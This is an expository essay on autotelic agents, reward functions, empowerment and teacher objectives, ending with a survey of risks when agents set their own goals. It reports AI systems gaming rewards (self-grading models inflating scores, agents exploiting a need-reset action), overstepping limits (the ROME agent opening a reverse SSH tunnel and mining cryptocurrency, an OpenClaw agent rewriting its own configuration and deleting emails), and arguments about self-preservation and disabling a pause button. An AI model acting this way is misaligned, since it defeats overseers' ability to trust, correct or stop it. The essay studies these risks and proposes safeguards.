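Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting a Markov reward could express only some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method for constructing a suitable reward or determining that none exists. Even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, so Alice needs to know which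 environment Bob will be in.

The two-table task involves a simple preference for variety, which is typical of autotelic agents. Learning progress and the reward for neglected actions in the worm experiment also depend on the past. A designer can get around the problem by adding memory to the state. If the robot's state records what it did at the first table, a reward at the second can favour the other action. Many autotelic agents similarly keep records of their own competence. A single reward may then describe how such an agent chooses, but only if we count those records as part of its state.

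### When is a reward enough?

Abel and colleagues gave counterexamples but, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes, no general conditions for when a reward exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) supplied such conditions. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising expected total reward. The paper starts from preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and shows that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if five conditions hold.

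| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | It has no view about a goal it cannot represent |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | Stacking over pushing, pushing over lifting, lifting over stacking |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change their order | It wants the most learning that keeps average breakages under a limit |
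| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | It will accept no risk of a breakage, however small, for any amount of learning |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories can weaken a preference between them but not reverse it | It wants its second activity to differ from its first |

The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility, and they already guarantee a reward of a trivial kind. The reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the whole history so far, so the agent might need a complete memory of its past to compute it. The fifth condition removes this burden. With it, the utility of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

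$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. The robot at the two tables breaks this rule. After pushing at the first table it prefers lifting at the second, and after lifting it prefers pushing. No discount between 0 and 1 can turn a preference round.

Bowling and colleagues also distinguish an agent's own preferences from its designer's, a distinction the objection blurs. $J$ ranks any two policies, so it describes what MAGELLAN's designers wanted quite well, whether or not the agent has preferences that meet the five conditions.

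Completeness is the hardest condition to meet for an agent whose goals grow. Having no view about two options differs from being indifferent between them, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that cannot be compared. An agent with no concept of a pyramid has an even more basic problem, because it cannot yet consider a comparison that involves one.

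### Options the agent could not have ranked

In standard Bayesian learning, new evidence rules out possibilities, so the set only shrinks. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models the opposite case, in which a decision maker discovers possibilities that were missing from the set. Columbus could weigh the chances of sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not the chance of discovering a new continent.

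In Karni and Vierø's theory, a possible state of the world assigns a result to each action, so two actions and two results give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third result raises this to 3² = 9, and discovering a third action instead raises it to 2³ = 8. Karni and Vierø assume that the decision maker's preferences among the old options stay the same after the discovery. They prove that the old states then keep their relative probabilities and that the new utility function agrees with the old one on the old results.

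For example, suppose a robot gives its four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then discovers a third result. If it gives the new states 0.2 in total, the old ones shrink to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, so the first is still four times as likely as the last. The theory does not determine how the robot should arrive at the 0.2, or how much it should value the new result, which only its preferences after the discovery reveal.

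This is close to what happens when the block-building arm hears the word "pyramid". One utility function describes it before and a larger one afterwards. An observer who already knew about pyramids could have written the larger function from the start, but the arm could not have used it. The meaning of $J$, the arm's average success across its goals, changes too. If the arm has mastered its three goals, $J$ is 1. Once pyramids, which it cannot yet build, count as a fourth goal, $J$ falls to 0.75, although the arm has not become worse at anything.

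The arm's rule already fixed how it would treat any new goal, including pyramids, as a defender of the objection could point out. This explains how a fixed rule can produce preferences that nobody listed. But the rule does not determine which goals the arm will encounter or which ones it will get better at with practice, so two arms with the same rule and different teachers could end up practising quite different things.

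### Learning to value something new

Karni and Vierø keep the old tastes fixed, but people sometimes come to care about something that meant little to them before. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the deliberate effort to change in this way "aspiration". Her essay *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) contrasts it with self-cultivation, using two examples from her own life. While visiting relatives in Hungary, she gave up vegetarianism to be a good guest, which was self-cultivation because it served a value she already held. Beginning a doctorate in classics was aspiration. She could not say exactly what she would gain, and worked through thousands of pages of translation partly to find out.

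In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) considers a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values someone already has, the person is only working out what was already there, but if it doesn't follow from them, the person did not create it. The objection to autotelic agents presents the same dilemma, because a goal that follows from the designer's rule is nothing new and one that arises in some other way is not the agent's choice.

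Callard's answer is that learners can judge themselves by a standard they do not yet fully grasp. A music student who listens badly at first judges those attempts by the appreciation they hope to acquire. The student's present desires can explain why they practise, so the future does not have to cause anything. But whether those desires are well directed depends on a value that the student only partly grasps. Parents and teachers can help, though Callard holds that they usually cannot do this work for the learner.

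The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* accepts that Callard has identified a real phenomenon but finds her explanation "more baffling than enlightening". It objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. If a beginner already enjoys music a little, an ordinary desire to hear more may be enough to explain the change.

On either view, choosing goals by learning progress is closer to self-cultivation. The agent takes up pyramids because they offer progress, which its rule already favoured, and drops them when progress stops. By contrast, someone who has come to love music keeps listening when there is little left to learn. For a machine to change in this way, practising a goal would have to change what counts as a reason for choosing it. Researchers could look for this by checking whether an agent returns to a mastered goal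 more often than its original rule predicts, though they would have to rule out habit and errors in its estimates of progress.

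## What would a teacher have to value to leave the choice of goals to the learner?

A utility function may reveal little about a learner whose goals keep changing, but it can still be a useful description of the learner's teacher. The teacher has to choose between lessons, and its choices depend on what it is trying to maximise. There are four obvious candidates:

- the learner's success at a task that the teacher has chosen;
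- the learner's progress, added up over all its goals;
- the number of outcomes the learner can bring about;
- the value to the learner of its options, when nobody yet knows what it will want.

The first is ordinary instruction. ALP-GMM, which uses learning progress to choose tracks for a simulated walker, comes close to the second. The third comes from robotics and the fourth from economics.

### Empowerment

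Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a utility function that would suit any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Their measure treats an agent's actions as a message sent through the world. It asks how much of the message the agent could recover from what it senses afterwards. For a sequence of actions $A$ and a later state $S$, empowerment is

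$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which Skew-Fit and DIAYN also use, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. If each action always has the same result and the agent can reach $k$ different states, empowerment is $\log_2 k$, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. Noise lowers empowerment. Two buttons that always work give 1 bit, but if each produces the other's result 10 per cent of the time, they give 0.53 bits.

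This definition does not suit teaching as it stands. Because the maximum covers all possible actions, an untrained arm has as much empowerment as a skilled one with the same motors. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A lesson changes the learner and not the world, so it does not change objective empowerment. A teacher could raise subjective empowerment just by making the learner overconfident. For teaching, it makes more sense to treat the learner's skills as its actions and count the outcomes it can produce on purpose, as the example below does.

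### Preference for flexibility

The economist David Kreps studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of someone who must choose a menu today for a dinner several months away. A diner who is sure to want fish gains nothing from a menu that also offers steak. Someone who prefers a menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone must therefore be unsure which they will want.

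Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people for whom a menu is never worse than any part of it. Under mild further conditions, such a person acts as if the value of a menu $x$ were

$$V(x) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

where $s$ is a possible future taste, $p(s)$ is its probability, and $U(b,s)$ is the value of option $b$ to someone with that taste. For each taste, the formula takes the best option on the menu, and then it averages over the tastes.

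### One arm, three lessons

Suppose the block-building arm can, without fail, leave its three blocks apart or push two of them together. Its teacher has time for only one of three lessons. In the tower lesson, the arm learns to stack all three blocks. In the marks lesson, it learns to put a block on any of six marks on the table, which makes six new outcomes. In the shapes lesson, it learns to build a pyramid or a straight row. The arm always succeeds at what it has been taught and learns nothing else.

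The teacher's own task is the tower. The arm's later goal will be a tower, a pyramid or a row, with equal probability. Achieving that goal will be worth 10, and any other outcome will be worth nothing.

| Lesson | Success at the tower | Total progress | Outcomes the arm can produce | Expected value of its options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 100% | 1 | 3 (1.58 bits) | 3.3 |
| Marks | 0% | 6 | 8 (3 bits) | 0 |
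| Shapes | 0% | 2 | 4 (2 bits) | 6.7 |

Which of the three lessons a teacher gives the arm depends on the teacher's objective. A teacher that wants a tower gives the tower lesson. A teacher that maximises progress and one that maximises outcomes both give the marks lesson, which is worthless to the arm. A teacher that values the arm's options gives the shapes lesson, because the arm can then achieve its own goal in two cases out of three.

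A learner can also keep making progress without gaining outcomes. If the arm forgot the marks every night, a teacher rewarded for each improvement could teach them again every morning and collect another reward of 6, though the arm would never have more than eight outcomes. If the reward were absolute learning progress, the teacher would get the same reward when the arm forgot as when it learned.

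Kreps's formula includes two of the other objectives as special cases. If the arm's only possible future goal were to build a tower, the value of its options would depend only on whether it could build one. If each possible outcome were the favourite under exactly one taste, and all tastes were equally likely, the value would rise with the number of outcomes the arm could reach, so the formula would rank the lessons as empowerment does. The three teachers therefore differ in their assumptions about the arm's future goals, even if the first two don't frame their objectives that way.

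### Helpers that do not know the goal

In most experiments on enlarging another agent's options, the helper changes the surroundings and does not teach the agent anything. These experiments still show what happens when one agent acts to enlarge another's options.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded a helper for increasing a person's empowerment. In one simulation, heavy blocks trapped the person in the middle of a grid. The helper could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. Other helpers tried to infer the goal from the person's movements.

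| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The helpers that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the square the person was heading for. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no new evidence about the goal, so both were stuck. Helpers that increased the person's empowerment were slower but did not depend on a correct guess.

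Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot program that was not given the landing site's location. People landed successfully in 17 per cent of attempts when the copilot had trained only on the game's reward, and in 33 per cent when its training also included a bonus for the variety of positions the craft could reach, a rough substitute for empowerment. The bonus led the copilot to keep the craft steady, but when the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

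A landed craft has nowhere further to go, so a helper that only counts options has a reason to prevent the landing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) identifies this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, because the person may have a goal that closes off other goals. Kreps's formula handles the case better because it gives options no value in themselves. Once the pilot's wish to land is certain, a menu that offers only landing is worth as much as any menu with more options.

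Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for the number of states another agent, the leader, could reach within a set number of moves. When that number of moves was large enough, the helper held a door open so that the leader could get to an apple. In another layout, where the apple lay in a dead-end corridor, helpers that looked only a few moves ahead sometimes blocked the entrance, because the leader could reach fewer states from inside the corridor.

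For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler reward, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game, the leader collected about as much with this helper as with one rewarded directly for the leader's success. In a game of tag, helpers with the simpler reward protected the leader better than directly rewarded ones, probably because they received feedback at every step. But an agent's next action can also be hard to predict because the agent is undecided, so this reward encourages indecision as well as freedom.

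In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. They reasoned that a programmer who types predictable code has little influence over what comes next, so the assistant should write that code and stop at the next real decision. Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the next four words of a program. The first three words have a combined probability of 0.65, and all four have 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

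In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to another one. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent less of the accepted text.

A teacher might leave the choice of goals to the learner, except that a beginner may need to practise the routine parts. The teacher should therefore count the options that the learner will still have once the teacher has gone. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest a way to build this into an AI system. The system would assume a small, constant risk that it will start to act at random, which gives it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

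### One learner's options and another's

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the grid. An assistant helped a user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers then measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three moves later. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less influence than when the assistant moved at random.

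| What the assistant could do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user didn't need that corner. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant with the inferred goal froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had learned to expect random movements and had less to gain from stopping them.

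Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts in which the bystander had lost influence, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user then reached fewer goals.

A teacher with several learners faces the same problem, and a reward for progress makes it worse. If an hour's lesson raises one learner's success rate from 20 to 80 per cent and another's from 0 to 10 per cent, the teacher gets six times as much reward for teaching the first. It will always prefer learners who are easy to improve. Assigning it a single learner only partly solves this, because it can still prefer goals on which progress is easy, as in the marks lesson. However, a teacher rewarded for progress doesn't need a list of what the learner might want.

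Heitzig and Potham offer a reply that works for any measure of individual options. If person $h$ has $I_h$ bits of options, their system tries to maximise

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality. With $\xi = 1$, raising a learner from 0 to 0.1 bits counts slightly more than raising another from 3 bits to 4. If two learners have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for taking away the other's last bit. This protects slow learners and bystanders, provided that the designer remembers to include them in the sum.

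### Which outcomes matter?

Klyubin and colleagues accepted from the start that empowerment does not measure how useful an action is. If an animal in a dark cave can make a flash that its own eyes detect, the flash adds to its empowerment even if it does the animal no good.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a helper that maximises a person's empowerment leaves them unable to reach any of their goals. The person has four possible goals and three moves. The helper can give them either a board with seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, or controls that can reach any of the four. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each move, which makes eight choices, so the board provides $3 \times \log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment.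 The controls allow only 13 different courses of events, or 3.70 bits, so the helper chooses the board.

Measuring how much events reveal about the person's goal does not solve the problem. In another example, a person wants one of two outcomes, and the controls produce it 90 per cent of the time and neither outcome the rest of the time. If someone swaps the wires, each goal produces the other goal's outcome. An observer still learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person had, but the person's success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero. DIAYN can maximise the same kind of information without this problem because its skill numbers are arbitrary labels, but a learner's goals are for particular outcomes, so a teacher has to take account of which outcome belongs to which goal.

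Heitzig and Potham therefore count goals instead of states:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h(g)$ is roughly the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent $\zeta$, which must be above 1, gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. If someone can attain $k$ goals for certain, the result is $\log_2 k$, as with empowerment. With $\zeta = 2$, two goals that each succeed half the time together count half as much as one certain goal.

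This measure also gives a helper a reason to keep menus short. Heitzig and Potham assume that people sometimes pick the wrong option, and do so more often from longer menus. If $\beta$ measures how reliably someone picks what they want, the best number of options is about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives six options, and the person picks the right one about 60 per cent of the time. These results are about small mathematical models, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to later work.

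Defenders of counting outcomes can reply that a teacher who decides what matters may get it wrong, as the helpers with the wrong candidate goals did. They can also count more coarsely, treating a block on any of the six marks as one outcome. The shapes lesson then scores higher, leaving the arm with four outcomes where the marks lesson leaves it with three. But treating the differences between marks as unimportant is already a judgment about which goals the arm might set.

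### Goals missing from the list

Kreps's formula needs a list of tastes, and Heitzig and Potham's needs a list of goals. Whoever writes the list has great influence. If the teacher in the example gives the tower a probability of 0.8 and the other two shapes 0.1 each, the tower lesson is worth 8 and the shapes lesson is worth 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system may be able to manipulate its own list of goals, and they do not consider goals outside the list.

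The teacher could try to work out the list of possible tastes from the learner's choices, but Dekel and colleagues show that different tastes may lead to the same choices. Suppose the arm always prefers a longer menu of shapes to a shorter one. Each of its three possible tastes might have one favourite shape and rank the other two equally, or each might rank all three without ties. Both explanations predict the same choices between menus. Their predictions differ only when the menus include gambles, such as a coin toss between a pyramid and a row. With such menus, and standard assumptions about how people value gambles, the choices determine the tastes almost uniquely.

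Goals that nobody has conceived are a deeper problem, because neither the teacher nor the learner can put them on the list. The best reply is that people can prepare for surprises they cannot describe. A traveller, for example, may pack a knife and string without any particular use in mind. Kreps later reinterpreted the theory in this way, and Nehring (1999) treats a preference for flexibility as a possible sign that someone expects contingencies they cannot foresee.

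The teacher could do something similar by adding "something else" to the list. Suppose that this unknown wish is equally likely to be for any of 20 outcomes, including all those in the three lessons. The marks lesson covers eight of them, so it is worth 4 if the wish arises, and the shapes lesson covers four and is worth 2. If $q$ is the probability of "something else", the marks lesson becomes the better choice when

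$$4q > 6.7(1-q) + 2q$$

which is true when $q$ is above about 77 per cent. Counting outcomes is therefore a reasonable policy for a teacher who knows almost nothing about what the learner will want, and a poor one for a teacher who knows a little.

This reply still relies on the teacher being able to describe the 20 outcomes, and the formula does not determine $q$. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether someone who acts as if they had a complete list of their future tastes has failed to foresee anything. Ahn and Sarver compare people's choices of menus with what they later pick from them, and characterise the case in which a person completely overlooks a taste that does arise. A teacher could use the same comparison to find out that its list was too short, but only after the learner had wanted something unexpected.

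### What a utility function captures and what it leaves out

A utility function makes a teacher's priorities explicit enough to test. We can use it to explain why two well-meaning teachers would give different lessons, and to predict specific failures, such as the hovering spacecraft and the useless switches. It can also explain why a teacher would leave the choice of goals to the learner, since a teacher that values options gains nothing by choosing for the learner while the learner's wishes are still unknown.

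However, Kreps's formula treats the learner's future tastes as given, whereas teaching often changes them. After the shapes lesson, the arm's options are worth 6.7. If the teacher could also train the arm never to want a tower, those options would be worth 10, although the arm could do nothing new. Heitzig and Potham note a related risk, that their system might give people false beliefs about one another when this helps those people attain their goals. A designer could require the teacher to value options by the tastes the learner would have had without the teacher. But then the teacher would get no credit for introducing the learner to music it came to love.

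A larger menu can also harm the person who receives it. People may face temptation, find long menus confusing, or need to commit themselves, so Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's assumption that more options never hurt. Their version of his model can represent a learner who wants fewer options, so these cases are a problem for Kreps's assumption but not for utility functions in general.

A learner's refusal is harder to represent. Suppose the arm turns down the shapes lesson because it is practising something else. A teacher that maximises the value of the arm's options would treat the refusal as evidence about the arm's preferences. If it still expected the lesson to add 6.7 to that value, it would give the lesson anyway, even with a penalty of 5 for overriding the arm.

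Heitzig and Potham's analysis of an off switch follows the same pattern, with the system respecting a person's refusal of help only when the person would lose little by refusing. The system usually lets a person pause it, because that is one of the things the person might want. But it may disable the pause button if the person would lose too much help in the meantime, and it usually prevents the person from destroying it.

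Our test for widening an agent's goals without fixing them includes the freedom to decline. Protecting that freedom with a penalty so large that no gain could outweigh it would break the continuity condition that Bowling and colleagues require for a reward. The freedom to decline therefore works better as a limit on what the teacher may do than as another quantity for it to maximise.

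## What can go wrong when an agent sets its own goals, and which limits help?

A learner that can decline its teacher's goals can also choose bad ones. It might pick goals that are easy to satisfy, or that it can easily count as satisfied when they aren't. It might also do damage while practising a harmless goal, or adopt a goal that people would reject. These failures have different causes, so a limit that prevents one may not prevent the others.

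### Satisfied needs and an unsolved task

Some designers give an agent artificial needs, which build up like hunger and produce a reward when the agent relieves them. The agent can't relieve more need than it has, so its total reward is bounded, and researchers have proposed such rewards as a safer alternative to unbounded ones. Metoyer tested this idea experimentally in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026).

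The agent lived in a small grid world. It had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps, for a reward of up to 1. It also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ started at 0.5 in every episode and grew slightly at each step. The overall drive and the reward for a step were

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{3} h_k^2, \qquad r = D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}$$

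The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and picking up the key at that point would earn about 0.25. When a need grows back, the agent loses as much reward as it can regain by relieving it again, so the needs can never add more than 0.75 to an episode's total.

Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to zero and did nothing else. Across four training settings, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the action reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none. The table compares versions of the first task in one of the four settings.

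| Version | Runs that solved the task (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Needs, no reset action | 20 |
| No needs, task reward only | 11 |
| Needs and a free reset | 1 |
| Needs and a reset that costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Needs and a reset that costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Needs and a reset that costs 1 | 20 |

The trained agents earned a total reward of about 0.7, and their actions stayed close to random. On each of 200 sampled layouts, they could have earned at least 1.46 by resetting the needs once or twice and then solving the task. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent already hits the reset often enough to collect most of the available relief, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence on training. The experiments did not test this explanation. The study used two grid tasks and one learning algorithm, so other learners might avoid the problem.

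### Does this apply to agents that write their own goals?

Metoyer's agents had fixed needs and did not choose goals. The result applies most directly to agents that can trigger their own success signal without achieving anything, such as a language-model agent that grades its own work. The agent on the five-by-five grid can't do this because it has to enter the target cell.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to answer a question and then grade their own answer. When the grade was also the reward, one model's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, quality reached about 0.20. When the models' grades didn't affect their reward, they still overrated their summaries, but by about 0.55 instead of 0.92.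 The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, for labeling film reviews as positive or negative. An agent is therefore probably more likely to misjudge its success at a self-written goal such as "tell a moving story" than at one such as "sort this list".

Learning progress gives an agent no reason to repeat a goal it has mastered, and the setter in Absolute Zero gets no reward for problems that are always solved. These selection rules don't correct a judge's mistakes, though. Suppose an agent finds a trick that raises the share of its attempts that a lenient judge accepts from 10 to 60 per cent. Its measured learning progress is 0.5 whether or not the successes are real, so the agent goes back to practising the trick. This could happen with LMA3, whose judge accepted about one failure in 11.

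Penalizing the shortcut worked in Metoyer's experiments because the designer knew which action to penalize. An agent that keeps writing new goals can find new shortcuts. Keeping the judge out of the agent's control, as Africa and Ting recommend, is a more general limit, though the agent can still exploit the judge's errors.

### Damage on the way to a harmless goal

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers used to train ROME, a language-model agent for programming. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. They then compared the times of the violations with their training logs and found that the agent had caused them by running code. In one case it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that can let an outside computer past a firewall. It had also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.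 The agent had not been told to do either of these things, and its tasks did not require them.

ROME was training on assigned tasks rather than setting its own goals, and it is unclear whether it pursued mining as a lasting aim. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. The incident is still relevant to autotelic agents because a list of forbidden goals would not have prevented it. The assigned goals were ordinary, and the damage came from what the agent tried while pursuing them.

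An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't foresee. If one new action in 1,000 is disastrous, an agent that tries 1,000 new actions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask how a system can find good outcomes without ever testing catastrophic ones. They propose a simple benchmark in which a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without trying any that hit a wall. Practising in simulation avoids real damage, but they expect many near-term failures when agents move from simulation to the real world.

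### Goals that people would reject

Learning progress doesn't measure whether a goal is worth achieving, so OMNI adds a filter for interesting goals. Without a filter, a kitchen robot that was getting better at breaking glasses would keep practising that, just as it would if it were getting better at washing them.

The documented cases of agents adopting unwanted goals are weaker than this example. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites a report about an agent running on OpenClaw, a system for autonomous assistants. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This shows how an agent's aims could change unnoticed, but not that the new aims were harmful.

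Zhao and colleagues report an "uh-oh moment" in Absolute Zero. While planning a puzzle, a small Llama model wrote that the aim was to outsmart both machines and "less intelligent humans". The prompt had asked for a puzzle that would be hard for a test subject to work out, so the text is better evidence of an unpleasant style than of a goal the model would pursue elsewhere.

A more capable agent might adopt some goals because they help with almost everything else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that these include self-preservation, since an agent can't finish a task after someone switches it off, and gaining more control over its surroundings, including people. An agent with thousands of its own goals would have a reason to pursue these two for almost every one of them. The argument is theoretical, and it applies even if the original goals are harmless.

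### Why it is hard to know in advance

Ecoffet and colleagues examine open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without working towards a fixed end. They distinguish what designers want, what the system rewards, and what the agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward usually measures what the designer wants directly, such as accuracy for a program that sorts images. In open-ended search, a reward such as learning progress is a guess about which conditions will lead to good results.

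The agents' own drives can then stop matching the reward. Hunger helped people survive and reproduce, which evolution rewarded, but in rich countries overeating now kills more people than starvation does. Small changes can also have large effects as a complex system develops. People released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, but the toads didn't solve it and caused serious ecological damage.

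Sheth and colleagues turn this into a more exact argument, using a definition from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Novel means that, however much the observer knows at time $t$, some later product will be harder to predict. Learnable means that watching for longer makes predictions better. Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk of a future product $A$ as

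$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

where $h(A)$ is the harm it does and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned so far. The next product may fall below an acceptable level of risk while a later one exceeds it, so a safety test passed today may not cover what the system does next year.

This is a good reason to test repeatedly, but it doesn't show that open-ended systems can't be made safe. What a system produces can be unpredictable without being harmful. For example, nobody can say which tower a block-building arm will build next, but the arm will not leave the table. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment, and Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether people can control an open-ended search. Many autotelic agents also don't meet the definition of open-endedness, because an agent with a fixed goal space eventually stops producing anything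 surprising.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it changes | Cost in exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid some goals | The repertoire | The forbidden goals, and any that the agent can reach only through them |
| Filter goals with a model of human values | The selection rule, or the repertoire if the filter removes goals entirely | Harmless goals that the filter rejects by mistake |
| Keep a person able to stop the agent | Neither, unless the agent learns from being stopped | The practice lost at each stop |
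| Shape interests through teaching | The repertoire if the teacher describes goals, the selection rule if the teacher rewards choices | Less practice on goals that the teacher ignores |

None of these has to prescribe a goal, though a filter strict enough to leave only one would do so in effect.

**Forbidding goals.** In *AutoRT* (2024), robots explore a building while one model describes what they see and another proposes tasks. The second model must follow a "Robot Constitution", which rules out unsafe tasks and tasks the robot's body can't manage, such as lifting something too heavy. It may propose anything else. A separate, optional rule does prescribe a goal, by requiring the robot to follow a person's command.

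A ban can rule out more than it appears to. A robot that isn't allowed to handle knives can't make any recipe that requires chopping. Sheth and colleagues also discuss keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. This would restrict an agent much more, since it might never get far enough to find anything very new.

Banning a goal also doesn't stop an agent from causing the same outcome by accident. A robot that may not choose the goal "break a glass" can still break one while fetching a plate. Preventing that requires limits on actions, such as keeping the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to anything valuable. ROME was meant to stay in a sandbox, but its actions reached beyond it.

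**Filtering by human values.** A designer could use a filter to make harmful goals very unlikely to be chosen, as OMNI does with boring ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 goals, 100 of them harmful, and the filter judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It lets through five harmful goals and rejects 495 harmless ones. Its mistakes are likely to involve unfamiliar goals, which exploration is meant to find. Training an agent to pass the filter would probably expose further flaws in it, as Zhang and colleagues expect with models of interest.

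**Stopping the agent.** Ideally, a stop button would leave the agent's choice of goals unchanged and barely reduce its exploration. But someone has to notice the problem and be able to stop the agent. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had been told to ask before acting but lost that instruction when the system condensed its memory. It began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Constant supervision takes a lot of work, so they suggest that lightweight automatic monitors check everything and pass worrying cases to people. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) recommends also monitoring how an agent's goals change.

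The agent must also have no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which studies agents that accept correction and shutdown, adds that an agent should not try to get itself shut down. It also proves that no procedure can determine for every possible agent whether it is still safe after someone has hacked it. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible. This favours short periods of autonomy with checks between them, though it makes long projects harder.

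Ecoffet and colleagues cite the tame foxes that breeders produced within 30 generations as evidence that people can shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But breeding works by choosing which animals reproduce. The equivalent for machines would be to discard agents with unwelcome interests, which is different from teaching one agent new interests.

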